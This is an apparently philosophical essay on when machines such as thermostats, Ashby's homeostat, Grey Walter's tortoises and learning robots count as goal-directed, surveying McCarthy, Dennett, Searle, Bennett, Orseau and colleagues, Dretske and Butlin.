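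Like the car's speed controller on the slope, the thermostat needs no information about the window. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* observes that a driver using cruise control can predict how long a journey will take but not how much fuel it will use, because the system varies the fuel to hold the speed. Someone who knows the thermostat's set point can predict the room's temperature without knowing about the window, but can't predict how long the heater will run. With the timer, they could predict the heater's running time but not the temperature. The loop therefore explains how different actions can lead to the same result, which a fixed schedule can't do.

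Feedback can also make an error worse. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that chases a moving light and overshoots. The overshoot produces a stronger signal in the opposite direction, the machine swings back even further, and eventually it misses the light altogether. They compared this with patients who have disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. The comparison counts in favour of their approach because it treats the patient's failure and the machine's as the same kind of fault.

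### Taylor's objections

The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* carried the philosopher Richard Taylor's criticism of the paper and a reply to it. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) argued that the definitions were too broad. He noted that a still object would count as behaving if the things around it moved. This is a minor problem, since a motionless rock supplies no energy and is excluded at the first division. His doubts about goals are harder to answer. He saw no easy way to identify a lifeless object's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo that misses its ship eventually runs down and sinks, which puts it in a definite spatial relation to the seabed. We still say it was aiming for the ship, partly because we know what torpedoes are for.

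Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, gives a pendulum returning to rest as an example of something that plainly isn't directed at a goal. Yet when a pendulum swings a little further from the vertical, gravity pulls it back more strongly, much as many controllers act more strongly on a larger error. The 1943 scheme could exclude the pendulum as passive, because its energy comes from whoever pushed it. Nahas reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor, now allowed passive behaviour to be purposeful and gave a compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. A compass needle pushed aside swings back to north much as a pendulum swings back to the vertical, so it is difficult to call one purposeful and not the other.

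The obvious fix is to require a part that measures the gap between the system's state and its goal and controls a separate supply of energy, as the metal strip in a thermostat does. But an observer would have to look inside the system to find that part, and the 1943 method deliberately ignored internal structure.

Another objection was that purposes can concern things that don't exist. Someone may search the house for matches when there are none left, and no signals from the matches can steer the search. A set point deals with part of this difficulty. If somebody sets a thermostat to 30 °C in a room that never gets above 25 °C, the error is still well defined and the heater stays on. But the person looking for matches is also wrong about what is in the house, and the thermostat has no comparable belief about its room. A predictive system comes closer to this kind of error. If the mouse stops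 suddenly, the cat is running towards a place the mouse will never reach, and a machine that extrapolates can make the same mistake.

Rosenblueth and Wiener based their reply on a comparison, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes. They imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a human being or mechanical sense organs and controls were guiding the car. There may be no difference while the man is in view. If he slips into a house unseen, a human driver may go on hunting for him further up the road, but a car that steers only by signals from the man no longer has any to follow. In a further answer, Taylor explained purpose in terms of beliefs and desires, including tacit beliefs such as a man's belief that his chair will hold him.

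### Ashby's homeostat

A thermostat can't repair its own loop. If an electrician wires it backwards, so that it heats a warm room but not a cold one, the room ends up very hot or very cold, and nothing in the thermostat corrects the fault. The homeostat, which Ashby built in 1947 according to Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics*, could recover from this kind of fault.

The machine had four connected units, each with a magnet that could swing from side to side. The magnet's position determined the current its unit sent to the others, and the currents coming back pushed the magnet. If those currents tended to return displaced magnets to the middle, the machine was stable. If a magnet strayed past a fixed limit, a stepping switch in its unit moved to the next of 25 positions, each of which gave the incoming connections different strengths and directions. If the magnet was still outside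 the limit a few seconds later, the switch moved again. The four switches had 25⁴, or 390,625, possible combinations. Ashby took the values for the connections from a published table of random numbers.

Ashby tested the homeostat by interfering with it. Once it had settled, he reversed one connection by hand, so the current that had been pushing a magnet back now pushed it further out. The magnet crossed its limit, and the switch stepped through settings until the machine was stable again. In another test he joined two magnets so that they could only move together, and the homeostat reached a stable setting under that restriction too.

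Ashby chose the limits, the 25 settings available to each unit and the rule that crossing a limit triggers a change, but he did not choose the wiring the machine ended up with. The search was blind, since only a trial could show whether a setting was good. The machine kept no record of earlier solutions, so it might have to search again when an old problem came back.

### Grey Walter's tortoises

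In the late 1940s, the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built two small wheeled robots in Bristol and named them Elmer and Elsie. People called them tortoises because of their shells. Each had a photocell, a switch that closed when the shell hit something, a drive motor, a steering motor, and a circuit with two vacuum tubes.

The photocell turned with the steering, so in the dark a tortoise scanned for light as it looped across the floor. A moderate light stopped the steering motor and the tortoise headed for the light, but a very bright light made it turn away. After a collision it did not respond to light for a while, and alternately pushed and turned until it got clear.

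Walter tested the tortoises with lamps and obstacles and recorded their paths in long-exposure photographs. A tortoise placed between two lamps went to one and later wandered to the other instead of getting stuck halfway. Walter also reported that a bright light no longer repelled a tortoise when its battery was low, so it could enter its brightly lit hutch and recharge.

In front of a mirror, one of Walter's robot tortoises jigged about and its lamp flickered. The lamp was on whenever the steering motor was running. When the photocell picked up the lamp's reflection, the steering stopped and the lamp went out. With no light to follow, the steering started again and the lamp came back on. Walter remarked that people might take such behaviour in an animal as evidence of some self-awareness. But the lamp circuit explains all of the behaviour, and nothing in the circuit represents the tortoise.

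Walter's wiring determined which lights attracted a tortoise, which repelled it and what it did after a collision. Unlike the homeostat, the tortoises never changed their own connections. Still, the brightness of the lamp was not always enough to predict whether a tortoise would approach, because that also depended on its battery.

### Which machines pass

The thermostat passes the feedback test because it acts on the error and holds the temperature when somebody opens a window. The homeostat and the tortoises pass too. A taught-path robot with no sensor for the part fails if the goal is to pick the part up. If somebody moves the part, the arm carries on as the timer did. The control loops in the robot's joints pass when judged separately. Ktesibios's clock also passed only in part, because it regulated its water level but did not compare the hour it showed with the right one.

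The test concerns only how a system responds to the gap between its present state and its goal. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* suggests that some early cyberneticians overlooked where the goal comes from. A thermostat set to 20 °C passes the test whether a tenant chose that temperature, the factory preset it or the dial jammed there.

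## Describing a system by beliefs and goals because it is useful

If a fire heats the living room, where the thermostat is, someone in a cold study may say that the thermostat thinks the house is warm. The feedback test does not require this way of talking, because the set point and the error already explain what the thermostat does. But several writers have defended it because it helps people predict, compare and repair machines. If they are right, people can ascribe beliefs and goals to a system without looking inside it for them.

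### McCarthy's three beliefs

The best-known defence of this approach comes from John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence". In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour or repair it. He thought such ascriptions were perhaps never logically required, even for humans.

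McCarthy's thermostat, like the one described earlier, switches one degree either side of the set temperature. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He also ascribed one goal to it, that the room should be OK. On this description, a thermostat set to 20 °C believes at 19 °C that the room is too cold, and sends the furnace a message saying so.

McCarthy ascribed nothing else to the thermostat. It has no opinion about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo or even whether the heat is on. It also has no beliefs about its own beliefs, so it doesn't believe that it believes the room is too hot. Few machines of the time had such beliefs, but McCarthy expected programs to need them to reason about what they didn't know and where to find it out.

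The thermostat has no belief about whether the heat is on, so at 20 °C it believes that the room is OK whether the furnace is on or off. The description in terms of beliefs therefore leaves out the position of the switch, which affects what the machine does next.

McCarthy set conditions on the beliefs an observer may ascribe. They should be as consistent as possible and should change in a reasonable way, for example in response to observations. As far as possible, the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. An observer should also ascribe no more beliefs than the behaviour requires, so stones, which don't change or behave, get none. Greater complexity doesn't always make beliefs easier to ascribe. McCarthy found it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car, even though a car is more complex than a thermostat.

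He admitted that people can understand thermostats perfectly well without ascribing beliefs or goals to them, and that he chose the example partly to provoke. Still, he claimed the modest benefit that the same three beliefs and the same goal fit all thermostats, even though they measure temperature in different ways.

Describing a system by its beliefs also helps in diagnosing faults. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither had made a mistake. A controller had tried to turn off the flow of hot water and couldn't, because a valve was stuck. McCarthy knew where to look because he distinguished a false belief from a failed attempt, though he could have made the same distinction by talking about sensors and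 valves.

McCarthy's *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), a popular version of the argument, quotes the instructions for an electric blanket. They warn that a control placed on a radiator will "think" the entire room is hot and leave the bed too cold. McCarthy said the manufacturer could have left off the quotation marks. As with the thermostat by the fire, the control has made a mistake only if its state is about the room. There is a reason to read the state that way, because such a mistake would explain the cold bed, but the reason depends on what people want from the blanket.

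The condition for legitimacy is harder to meet than the condition for usefulness. A woman who thinks the room is too cold may fetch a jumper, shut the window or complain to the landlord, depending on what else she believes and wants. A thermostat that "thinks" the room is too cold will close a switch. The two ascriptions overlap but hardly express the same information. McCarthy preferred to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, and he refused to answer "unless it also does X" objections. But a belief that can't combine with other beliefs lacks much of what makes people's beliefs informative.

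McCarthy's argument is more convincing for computer programs. Even someone with a complete listing of a program may be unable to observe its present state, and a simulation might run a billion times too slowly. He gave the example of a time-sharing system, which divides a computer's time among many users. If the system won't run someone's job, the explanation may be that it believes the user has just had a turn or has used up their quota. A technician can often test these hypotheses without knowing much about how the program works internally.

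McCarthy argued that even perfect knowledge of the laws of nature wouldn't remove the need to describe systems by beliefs and goals. His example was a world of robots built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which each cell's next state follows from its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The robots could know this rule and the starting position exactly, but they could never predict the future by simulation, because their simulations would run more slowly than the world. He claimed, without proof, that a robot competing or cooperating with the others would need to ascribe beliefs and purposes to them.

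McCarthy's *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) compares ascribing beliefs to thermostats with including 0 and 1 in the number system. Nobody would need numbers if every set were empty or had one member, but mathematicians include 0 and 1 because the system works better with them. *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* (1983), another of his drafts, adds that leaving out the easy cases would be like starting the number system with 2.

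Comparing the thermostat to the numbers zero and one explains why a general theory of belief might cover trivial cases, but it doesn't show that the thermostat is such a case. Zero and one obey the same rules of addition and multiplication as every other number, whereas it is disputed whether the thermostat's three states obey the same rules as human beliefs.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett reached similar conclusions by asking how people predict what things will do. *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, describes his three strategies. People take the physical stance towards the weather, which they predict from the laws of physics. They take the design stance towards a computer, which they expect to do what it was built for. They take the intentional stance towards people, animals and sometimes machines such as thermostats, treating them as rational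 and as having beliefs relevant to their goals.

The physical stance is often unnecessary. The owner of an alarm clock can tell when it will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or a circuit, though a repairer has to know. Someone who takes the intentional stance goes further and works out what the system ought to believe, given what it can detect, and what it ought to want. They then predict that it will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

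Dennett, in *True Believers*, contrasted two views of what it is to have a belief. On one view, it is an objective fact about a person's insides, like having a virus. On the other, it is a matter of interpretation, more like having style or talent. Dennett tried to keep part of each view. He thought that whether the intentional stance predicts a system well is an objective fact, but that only someone who takes that stance can pick out the system's beliefs. A believer therefore need not contain a separate part for each belief.

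*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) reports that Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. An observer can describe it with a rule, "if the temperature is below the command, start heating", or with a goal, "make sure the temperature is close to the command". The two descriptions are about equally simple. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the shape of its path, so Newton's laws explain its fall better. A computer that plays Go is far simpler to describe by its goal of winning than by its inner workings.

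The thermostat is also a limiting case because its beliefs would have so little content. With a different sensor and output, the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank, since very little about it connects its states to heat. A system with richer senses and more ways of acting is harder to move to a new environment, because the change would alter its internal states. Dennett saw no single point at which a gradually improved thermostat would begin to really represent the world. He thought people and thermostats differ in degree, though the difference is very large.

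### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle thought that this use of "belief" made the word meaningless. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints his account of asking McCarthy what beliefs McCarthy's thermostat had, to which McCarthy replied with three. Searle called McCarthy's view his favourite among exaggerated claims made for computers.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that humans have beliefs while thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't, and that a theory is false if it implies otherwise. He thought a science of the mind should explain how a child differs from a piece of metal on the wall, which it can't do if it starts by attributing beliefs to both. He held that the causal powers of brains produce intentionality, the property of being about something, and that running a program is never enough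 by itself to produce it.

McCarthy replied that Searle had misunderstood him. He held only that ascribing beliefs to a system may be useful when it is the best way to express what someone knows about the system, not that all machinery has beliefs. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, he imagined telling a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The child already understands fooling and thinking, and can use these ideas to predict what will happen.

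This reply deals with telephones, but it awkwardly makes the ascription of beliefs depend on who is using it. A heating engineer gains nothing from saying that a thermostat has been fooled, so ascribing beliefs to the thermostat is useful to the child but not to the engineer. If usefulness is all that matters, they could disagree about whether it has beliefs without either being wrong about how it works.

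Dennett answered this kind of objection with the example of a lectern. One could predict that a lectern will stay put by saying that it wants to stay where it is and believes that standing still is the way to do so. The prediction would be correct, but everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put. For Dennett, the intentional stance is worth taking only when it gives predictions that would otherwise be unavailable or much harder to make. Many things still don't count as having beliefs on this account, though Searle would draw the line elsewhere.

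Searle's Chinese room shows why better predictions couldn't settle the dispute. A person in the room who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters, and the rules are good enough that the replies pass for those of an intelligent Chinese speaker. Anybody exchanging messages with the room would do best to treat it as a speaker who understands. Searle denied that the person understands Chinese, and concluded that a computer following such rules wouldn't understand it either. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy answered that the set of rules understands Chinese, even if the person applying them does not. The two could agree about every reply the room will give and still disagree about whether the rules understand Chinese.

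### Bennett's condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett accepted that we can learn something from thermostats, but thought it wrong to say that they have beliefs and desires. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he began from the principle that a thinking system does what it thinks will bring about what it wants. In an example from the philosopher Ned Block, a nickel puts a vending machine into a state in which one more nickel buys a Coke. Block compared this state to a desire for a nickel. Bennett objected that the machine doesn't fit the principle at all, because in that state it does nothing that it "thinks" will bring it a nickel.

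The thermostat does fit, since it "wants" the room warmer, "thinks" that closing the switch will make it so, and closes the switch. But a single mechanism also explains all this behaviour. Instead of saying that the thermostat tries to keep the room near 68 °F, people can say that its switch closes at 66 °F and opens at 70 °F. Bennett held that in such cases the mechanical account should prevail and that the account in terms of beliefs and desires is false.

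Under what he called the unity condition, describing a system by beliefs and goals is justified only if the description unites a set of actions that no single mechanical rule covers. Suppose an animal gets food by running, climbing, digging, swimming or keeping still, and responds to many different sights, smells and sounds. These situations may have nothing in common except that each gives the animal evidence that something it can do will lead to food. An observer who describes the animal by its goals can predict that it will go after a rabbit, even if they can't say how.

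A chameleon that catches flies with its tongue might fail the test. If a simple connection between the position of the fly and the movement of the tongue explains every strike, Bennett expected thoughtful people to say, "Oh, so that's all it was!" The animal with many routes to food would also fail if all its varied behaviour turned out to be one kind of movement set off by one trigger, such as a characteristic smell. The test depends on how situations seem to the animal, and they may seem more varied to a human observer.

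The philosopher Donald Davidson took this to mean that an animal could lose its beliefs when scientists discovered a single mechanism. Bennett replied that it matters only whether the mechanism exists, even if nobody knows about it. He differs sharply from McCarthy here. In Bennett's view, a child who doesn't know about metal strips may find it useful to say that a thermostat thinks, but that can't make the statement true.

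The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies might still have intentions. Bennett replied that there is little reason to speak of thoughts if one kind of stimulus always triggers the movement. But if the creature makes the same movement in response to many different clues, it can satisfy the condition, because the clues have nothing in common except that they are evidence about flies.

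Systems can also meet the condition to different degrees. Bennett approved of describing a system by its goals when thousands of mechanisms serve one goal, and thought it "permissible but not very good" in many intermediate cases. A heating system that could run a boiler, close windows and lower blinds, using several kinds of sensor, would meet the condition a little better than a plain thermostat. McCarthy observed that different thermostats work differently, but this doesn't help any of them meet it, because the variety has to exist within one system.

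The taught-path robot fails because one recorded list covers its movements. The learned-policy robot is harder to classify. Bennett meant by a single mechanism a rule that connects one kind of sensory input with one kind of movement, where the cases differ only in a few parameters. The robot therefore doesn't count as having only one mechanism just because one network computes every movement. If it only reaches for a single part in different positions, such a rule may need just two coordinates and an angle. If it also pushes parts away from the wall, and does so only when that makes them easier to lift, the rule has to cover more varied situations and movements. The more such behaviours the robot has, the stronger the case for describing it by its goal.

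Bennett used the same reasoning to test for beliefs about beliefs, which McCarthy's thermostat lacks. Suppose a monkey cries out when it sees a leopard, and other monkeys climb trees. It may only want them to climb. We can justify saying that it wants them to believe a leopard is near only if it cries out in a range of situations that the simpler goal doesn't cover. For example, if it sometimes cries out when it can see that all the others are already in trees, it can't then be trying to get them to climb.

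### Turning the stance into a calculation

Orseau and colleagues proposed a way to calculate whether a system is better described as an agent or as a device. In their terms, a device description gives a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, while an agent description gives a goal and assumes the system acts to achieve it. Since anything can be described either way, they ask which description predicts its behaviour better.

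There are many possible rules and many possible goals, so the method combines the members of each class into a mixture, a weighted average of their predictions. The observer starts by giving the two mixtures equal probability, and then updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / [M(agent) + M(device)]

Here M(agent) is the probability of the observed outputs, given the inputs, under the agent mixture, and M(device) is their probability under the device mixture. If M(agent) is nine times M(device), the probability of "agent" is 0.9.

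The test system was a triangle moving up, down, left or right on a small grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). The experimenters chose the triangle's path. A device rule could depend only on the kind of cell in front of the triangle (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons) and the triangle's last move. That gives 6 × 4 = 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, fixed rules. The device mixture also allowed for rules that the triangle follows only some of the time.

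In effect, the device mixture predicts by counting past moves. In a new situation, it gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has been in a situation n times and made the same move each time, the formula in *Agents and Devices* implies a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4) that it will make that move again. That is 2/5 after one occurrence and 7/10 after six.

The agent mixture contained four goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, a program worked out the best moves from every square. The method assumed that an agent usually makes a best move but may make another, and it averaged over all possible error rates. If a path has 20 steps and each is the only best move towards a certain balloon, the path has a probability of 1/21 under that goal. Twenty moves chosen at random would match the path about once in a trillion attempts.

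Such probabilities quickly become very small, so Orseau and colleagues reported them as negative log likelihoods. A negative log likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability with the minus sign dropped. A smaller figure means a better prediction.

In one case the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The figures were 18.16 for the device mixture and 11.31 for the agent mixture, which correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 77 million and 1 in 82,000. Both are small because any exact path is unlikely in advance, and only their ratio matters. The figures differ by 6.85, so the odds in favour of "agent" are e^6.85, or about 940 to 1, a probability of about 0.999.

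| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 to 1 for agent |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | about 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | over 250 million to 1 for device |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 to 1 for device |

On the roundabout route, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that it could have reached in 36. It still scored as an agent, and by a wider margin than on the direct route. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the balloon made up for the detours. A triangle that runs in circles does not score as an agent, because it makes the same turn whenever it is in the same situation and none of the four goals explains its path.

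The method gives "device" a probability of 0.92 for the random path, but neither mixture describes the path well. Giving each move a probability of 1/4 at every step would score 138.63, better than both. The method assumes that every system is either an agent or a device, so one of them must get the higher probability even when both describe the system badly.

In another case the triangle turned whenever it met a wall. A simple rule predicts its movements better than a desire to avoid walls does, though people may be tempted to describe it as having that desire. The published figures for this case are inconsistent, because the two log likelihoods, 20.09 and 45.55, differ by 25.46, while the paper gives 17.24 for the same comparison. The exact odds are therefore uncertain, but either figure favours "device" by more than ten million to 1.

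### How the observer affects the answer

Equal starting probabilities are a choice, and another observer might start by thinking that only one system in a thousand is an agent. After watching the triangle go straight to the magenta balloon, this observer would multiply odds of 1 to 999 by 940, giving "agent" a probability slightly under one half. Longer observation can overcome a difference in starting odds, because the evidence accumulates while those odds stay fixed.

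The choice of which descriptions to include can matter much more. On one path the triangle set off towards one balloon, changed course before reaching it and went to another. The device mixture scored 64.49 and an agent mixture that allowed only one goal per path scored 92.14, so "device" won by about a trillion to 1. Orseau and colleagues then scored the same path with a mixture in which agents could occasionally switch goals. It scored 30.30, and "agent" won by about 700 trillion to 1.

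*Agents and Devices* also describes an ideal version that covers every rule a computer could follow and gives shorter programs more weight. In this version, the agent description can have only a limited advantage, because a device program can include an interpreter, which is code that takes any goal and works out how to achieve it. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of that interpreter. The agent description's advantage grows if the observer also penalises programs that take a long time to run. McCarthy had similarly said that people ascribe beliefs because their knowledge and ability to predict are limited.

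The thermostat remains a borderline case however long the observer watches it. The heating rule and the temperature goal predict the same switching. If they predict each action with equal confidence, watching the thermostat doesn't change the probability of either description.

The two robots are easier to tell apart. If someone moves a part 3 cm to the left, the taught-path robot's recorded list still predicts exactly where its arm will go, but the goal of picking up the part predicts the wrong place. The same goal correctly predicts that the learned-policy robot will reach to the left, and it takes a few words to state, whereas the direct rule may need millions of weights.

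This doesn't mean that the learned-policy robot plans or represents its goal. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the program that suggests moves from the position on the board. It can play Go at a high level without searching ahead, so in that sense it is purely reactive. But its weights look like a long list of arbitrary numbers, and it is much simpler to say that it wants to win. The calculation uses only what a system did, so a system that made the same moves by luck would score as highly.

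## Learning as the source of a system's own reasons

To tell success for a reason from success by luck, the American philosopher Fred Dretske looked at how a system came to work as it does. He developed the idea in *Machines and the mental* (1985), the book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and the article "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999). In the 1985 paper he argued that computers lack something essential that people have, because the symbols a computer manipulates get their meaning from its users, and that meaning makes no difference to what the computer does.

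Dretske did not think that an observer's stance could supply the missing meaning. In a passage reprinted in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III*, he compared explaining thought to writing a recipe. Just as a recipe for candy can't list candy as an ingredient, a recipe for thought can't include an interpreter's attitudes, because interpreters already think. On this view, an observer may still use the intentional stance to predict what a thinker will do, but not to explain what thinking is.

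### Two questions about a garage door

*Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) explains Dretske's main distinction with a garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The rising temperature bends a metal strip in a thermostat, the strip closes a circuit, and current reaches the door's motor. This is the triggering cause, which sets off the movement at that moment.

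A visitor who knew all this would probably still wonder why anyone had connected a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the owner found that opening the door cools the house, wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or did it as a joke. An electrician could trace every wire without discovering the reason. That reason is the structuring cause, which led the owner to wire the system so that a bent strip opens the door instead of starting the furnace or ringing the doorbell.

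Dretske applied the distinction to behaviour, which he defined as a process in which a system's internal state causes a movement. A rat is behaving when it presses a lever, but not when an experimenter pushes its paw down.

Dretske wanted to show how beliefs can explain behaviour when nerves and muscles already seem to explain it completely. Someone walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes there is beer in the fridge, but nerve impulses and muscle contractions account for every movement of his legs. Dretske argued that the two explanations concern different causes. Biology explains how an internal state triggers a movement, while the meaning of that state can help explain why it triggers that movement rather than another.

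### A thermostat, a plant and a bird

Dretske built his account of meaning on indication. One thing indicates another if the two reliably go together. An unusually wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year and, in a dry region, that the year was wet.

An indicator can have effects that don't depend on its meaning. A letter full of bad news can hold a door open, but so could any other letter of the same thickness. Dretske therefore asked whether what a state indicates helps explain why it controls a movement.

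The bend of a thermostat's strip indicates the temperature, and the engineer connected the strip to the furnace for that reason. What the bend indicates therefore explains why the strip controls the furnace, but only through the engineer's beliefs and desires, which are the kind of reasons Dretske was trying to explain.

The scarlet gilia's flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin (2022) points out in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that the plant must have some internal state that goes with the season and causes the change. Nobody connected that state to the colour change. Presumably, plants whose flowers changed at that time left more offspring than plants whose flowers didn't. But that happened to the plant's ancestors. Nothing the state has indicated during this plant's own life explains why it changes the colour of the flowers.

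The bird differs from both because it learns. Suppose its visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view. At first the state has no particular connection with pecking. As the bird explores, it happens to peck at some red pellets and finds them good to eat. After several such meals, the state makes the bird peck. The state came to cause pecking because it occurred when red pellets were in view. If only blue pellets had been good to eat, the state that occurred when blue pellets were in view would have come to cause pecking instead.

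According to Dretske, the bird's visual state now has the function of indicating red pellets, so it represents them and amounts to a simple belief that they are there. Following the philosophers Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong, he thought of a belief as an internal map that a system uses to steer.

His account yields a definition on which a system's behaviour is its own when what its internal states mean to it explains that behaviour. Learning gives the states this explanatory role. Butlin sets out three conditions: the system has an internal state that correlates with some feature of the environment, it learns to produce a certain kind of output when it is in that state, and it learns this partly because of the correlation.

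Applying the definition requires knowing a system's history as well as its wiring. Lockery and Stich point out that a complete description of the nerves won't explain why one rat presses a lever when a light comes on and its identical twin doesn't. Researchers also have to know what happened to each rat.

### Applying the definition to the robots

The taught-path robot doesn't meet this definition, even though people say that an operator "teaches" it. Recording a position changes something inside the robot, but the recorded numbers don't indicate where the part is now. The robot's joint sensors do indicate its joint angles, but as with the thermostat, engineers used that fact to connect the sensors to the motors, and the robot didn't learn the connection.

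The learned-policy robot, by contrast, seems to meet all three conditions. One example is its habit of pushing parts away from the wall of the bin. During training, a pattern of activity in its network came to occur when the camera showed a part against the wall. Pushing in that situation often led to a successful lift, so the training procedure strengthened the connection between the pattern and the push. The engineers did not build that connection and may not know it exists.

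Dretske might not have agreed. Butlin notes that in 1993 Dretske called genuine artificial intelligence impossible, on the grounds that nothing can be both artificial and a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in artificial neural networks. Dretske also wrote to Dennett that people could, in principle, make an artefact that acquired meaning of its own, though it couldn't have any when it was made. Perhaps he meant only that nobody can build thoughts into a machine, in which case a machine could still learn them, like the one Turing proposed to teach.

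### Why the kind of learning matters

Butlin argues that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, AlexNet receives an image and assigns a probability to each category. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights to make the correct answer more likely. After enough images, some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the answer "panda". Training preserves the pattern's effect on the answer because the pattern correlates with pandas.

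AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but Butlin denies that it pursues any goal. It has a function that it can perform well or badly, but so does a heart, and a heart isn't an agent. Aguilera Dreyse (2013) similarly argues in *Mindedness* that Dretske's criterion applies to artefacts that we have no good reason to think have minds.

AlexNet used supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input. Its outputs did not affect which image it received next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback consists of a reward and a new situation, and the system's last action affects both. To do well, the system must learn which actions lead to situations where it can get more reward.

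Butlin explains how this works with Q-learning, the method behind a 2015 program that learned to play Atari video games at a human level. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. After each action, it corrects the estimate by a fraction of this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward it has just received, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

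Suppose the bin robot gets one attempt to grasp each part, with a reward of 1 for a lift. A grasp succeeds one time in five against the wall and four times in five in the open, so its value is 0.2 against the wall and 0.8 in the open. A push earns no reward, and the robot's estimate of its value starts at 0. Let γ be 0.9. The first time a push moves a part into the open, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0 = 0.72. If the procedure corrects the estimate by half the error, the estimate rises to 0.36, which is higher than the 0.2 for a grasp against the wall. A robot that picks the action with the highest estimate will now push first, though nobody told it that pushing was correct.

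Butlin calls behaviour of this kind instrumental, because the system produces an output for its later effects. He proposes that an entity is an agent if and only if it produces some outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. To be sensitive in this way, the process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs and serve to increase some form of feedback over a whole episode.

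AlexNet learns, but its learning isn't sensitive to the later effects of its outputs. A robot that follows an efficient route through a maze makes moves that help it reach its goal, but it hasn't learned anything if a programmer wrote the route. Butlin also doesn't count a system that learns which of several slot machines pays best, because its choices never change the situation it faces.

Some robots with learned policies wouldn't qualify either. Engineers could record everything a robot trained by reinforcement learning does and use supervised learning to train a second robot to make the same movements in response to the same images. Butlin argues that the second robot isn't an agent. The first pushes parts because pushing led to lifts, whereas the second pushes them because the recordings contain pushes. The same reasoning excludes a robot trained only to copy human demonstrations. The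 demonstrator knew what a push achieves, much as the thermostat's engineer knew what the strip indicates.

In 2022 Butlin reached the same conclusion about language models trained only to predict the next word, because their predictions do not affect the text they receive during training. He noted that developers also refined some models, such as InstructGPT, with reinforcement learning. That may change the conclusion, because the model is then rewarded for a whole response, and each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next.

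Butlin's argument is about agency, and he sets aside questions about representation. AlexNet may have states that represent pandas even though it has nothing to achieve by recognising one. If so, Dretske's conditions could still be right about how a state comes to mean something, but independent thought would also need Butlin's condition, because the states must guide what the system does.

### Instinctive behaviour

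On Dretske's account, a digger wasp's inherited way of stocking its nest is no more the wasp's own than the gilia's change of colour is the plant's own. Many people will find this hard to accept. Dennett objected that Dretske had not made clear why learning must connect the state to the movement, when evolution or a designer could do so.

One argument for requiring learning is that plants and thermostats would otherwise count too. Butlin calls this argument simple but unsatisfying, and it does assume that plants and thermostats should be excluded. He suggests that a better defence might appeal to autonomy, meaning that a system does not depend entirely on the information that went into its original form. Dung's view of autonomy is close to this.

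Dretske accepted that, on his account, an animal acting on instinct isn't acting for reasons of its own. He told Dennett that he didn't think there could be innate beliefs, because people use beliefs and desires to explain behaviour that an animal acquires during its life. But the account applies to each behaviour separately, so a wasp that learned where to find prey could hunt there for reasons of its own, even if it had inherited the way it stocks its nest.

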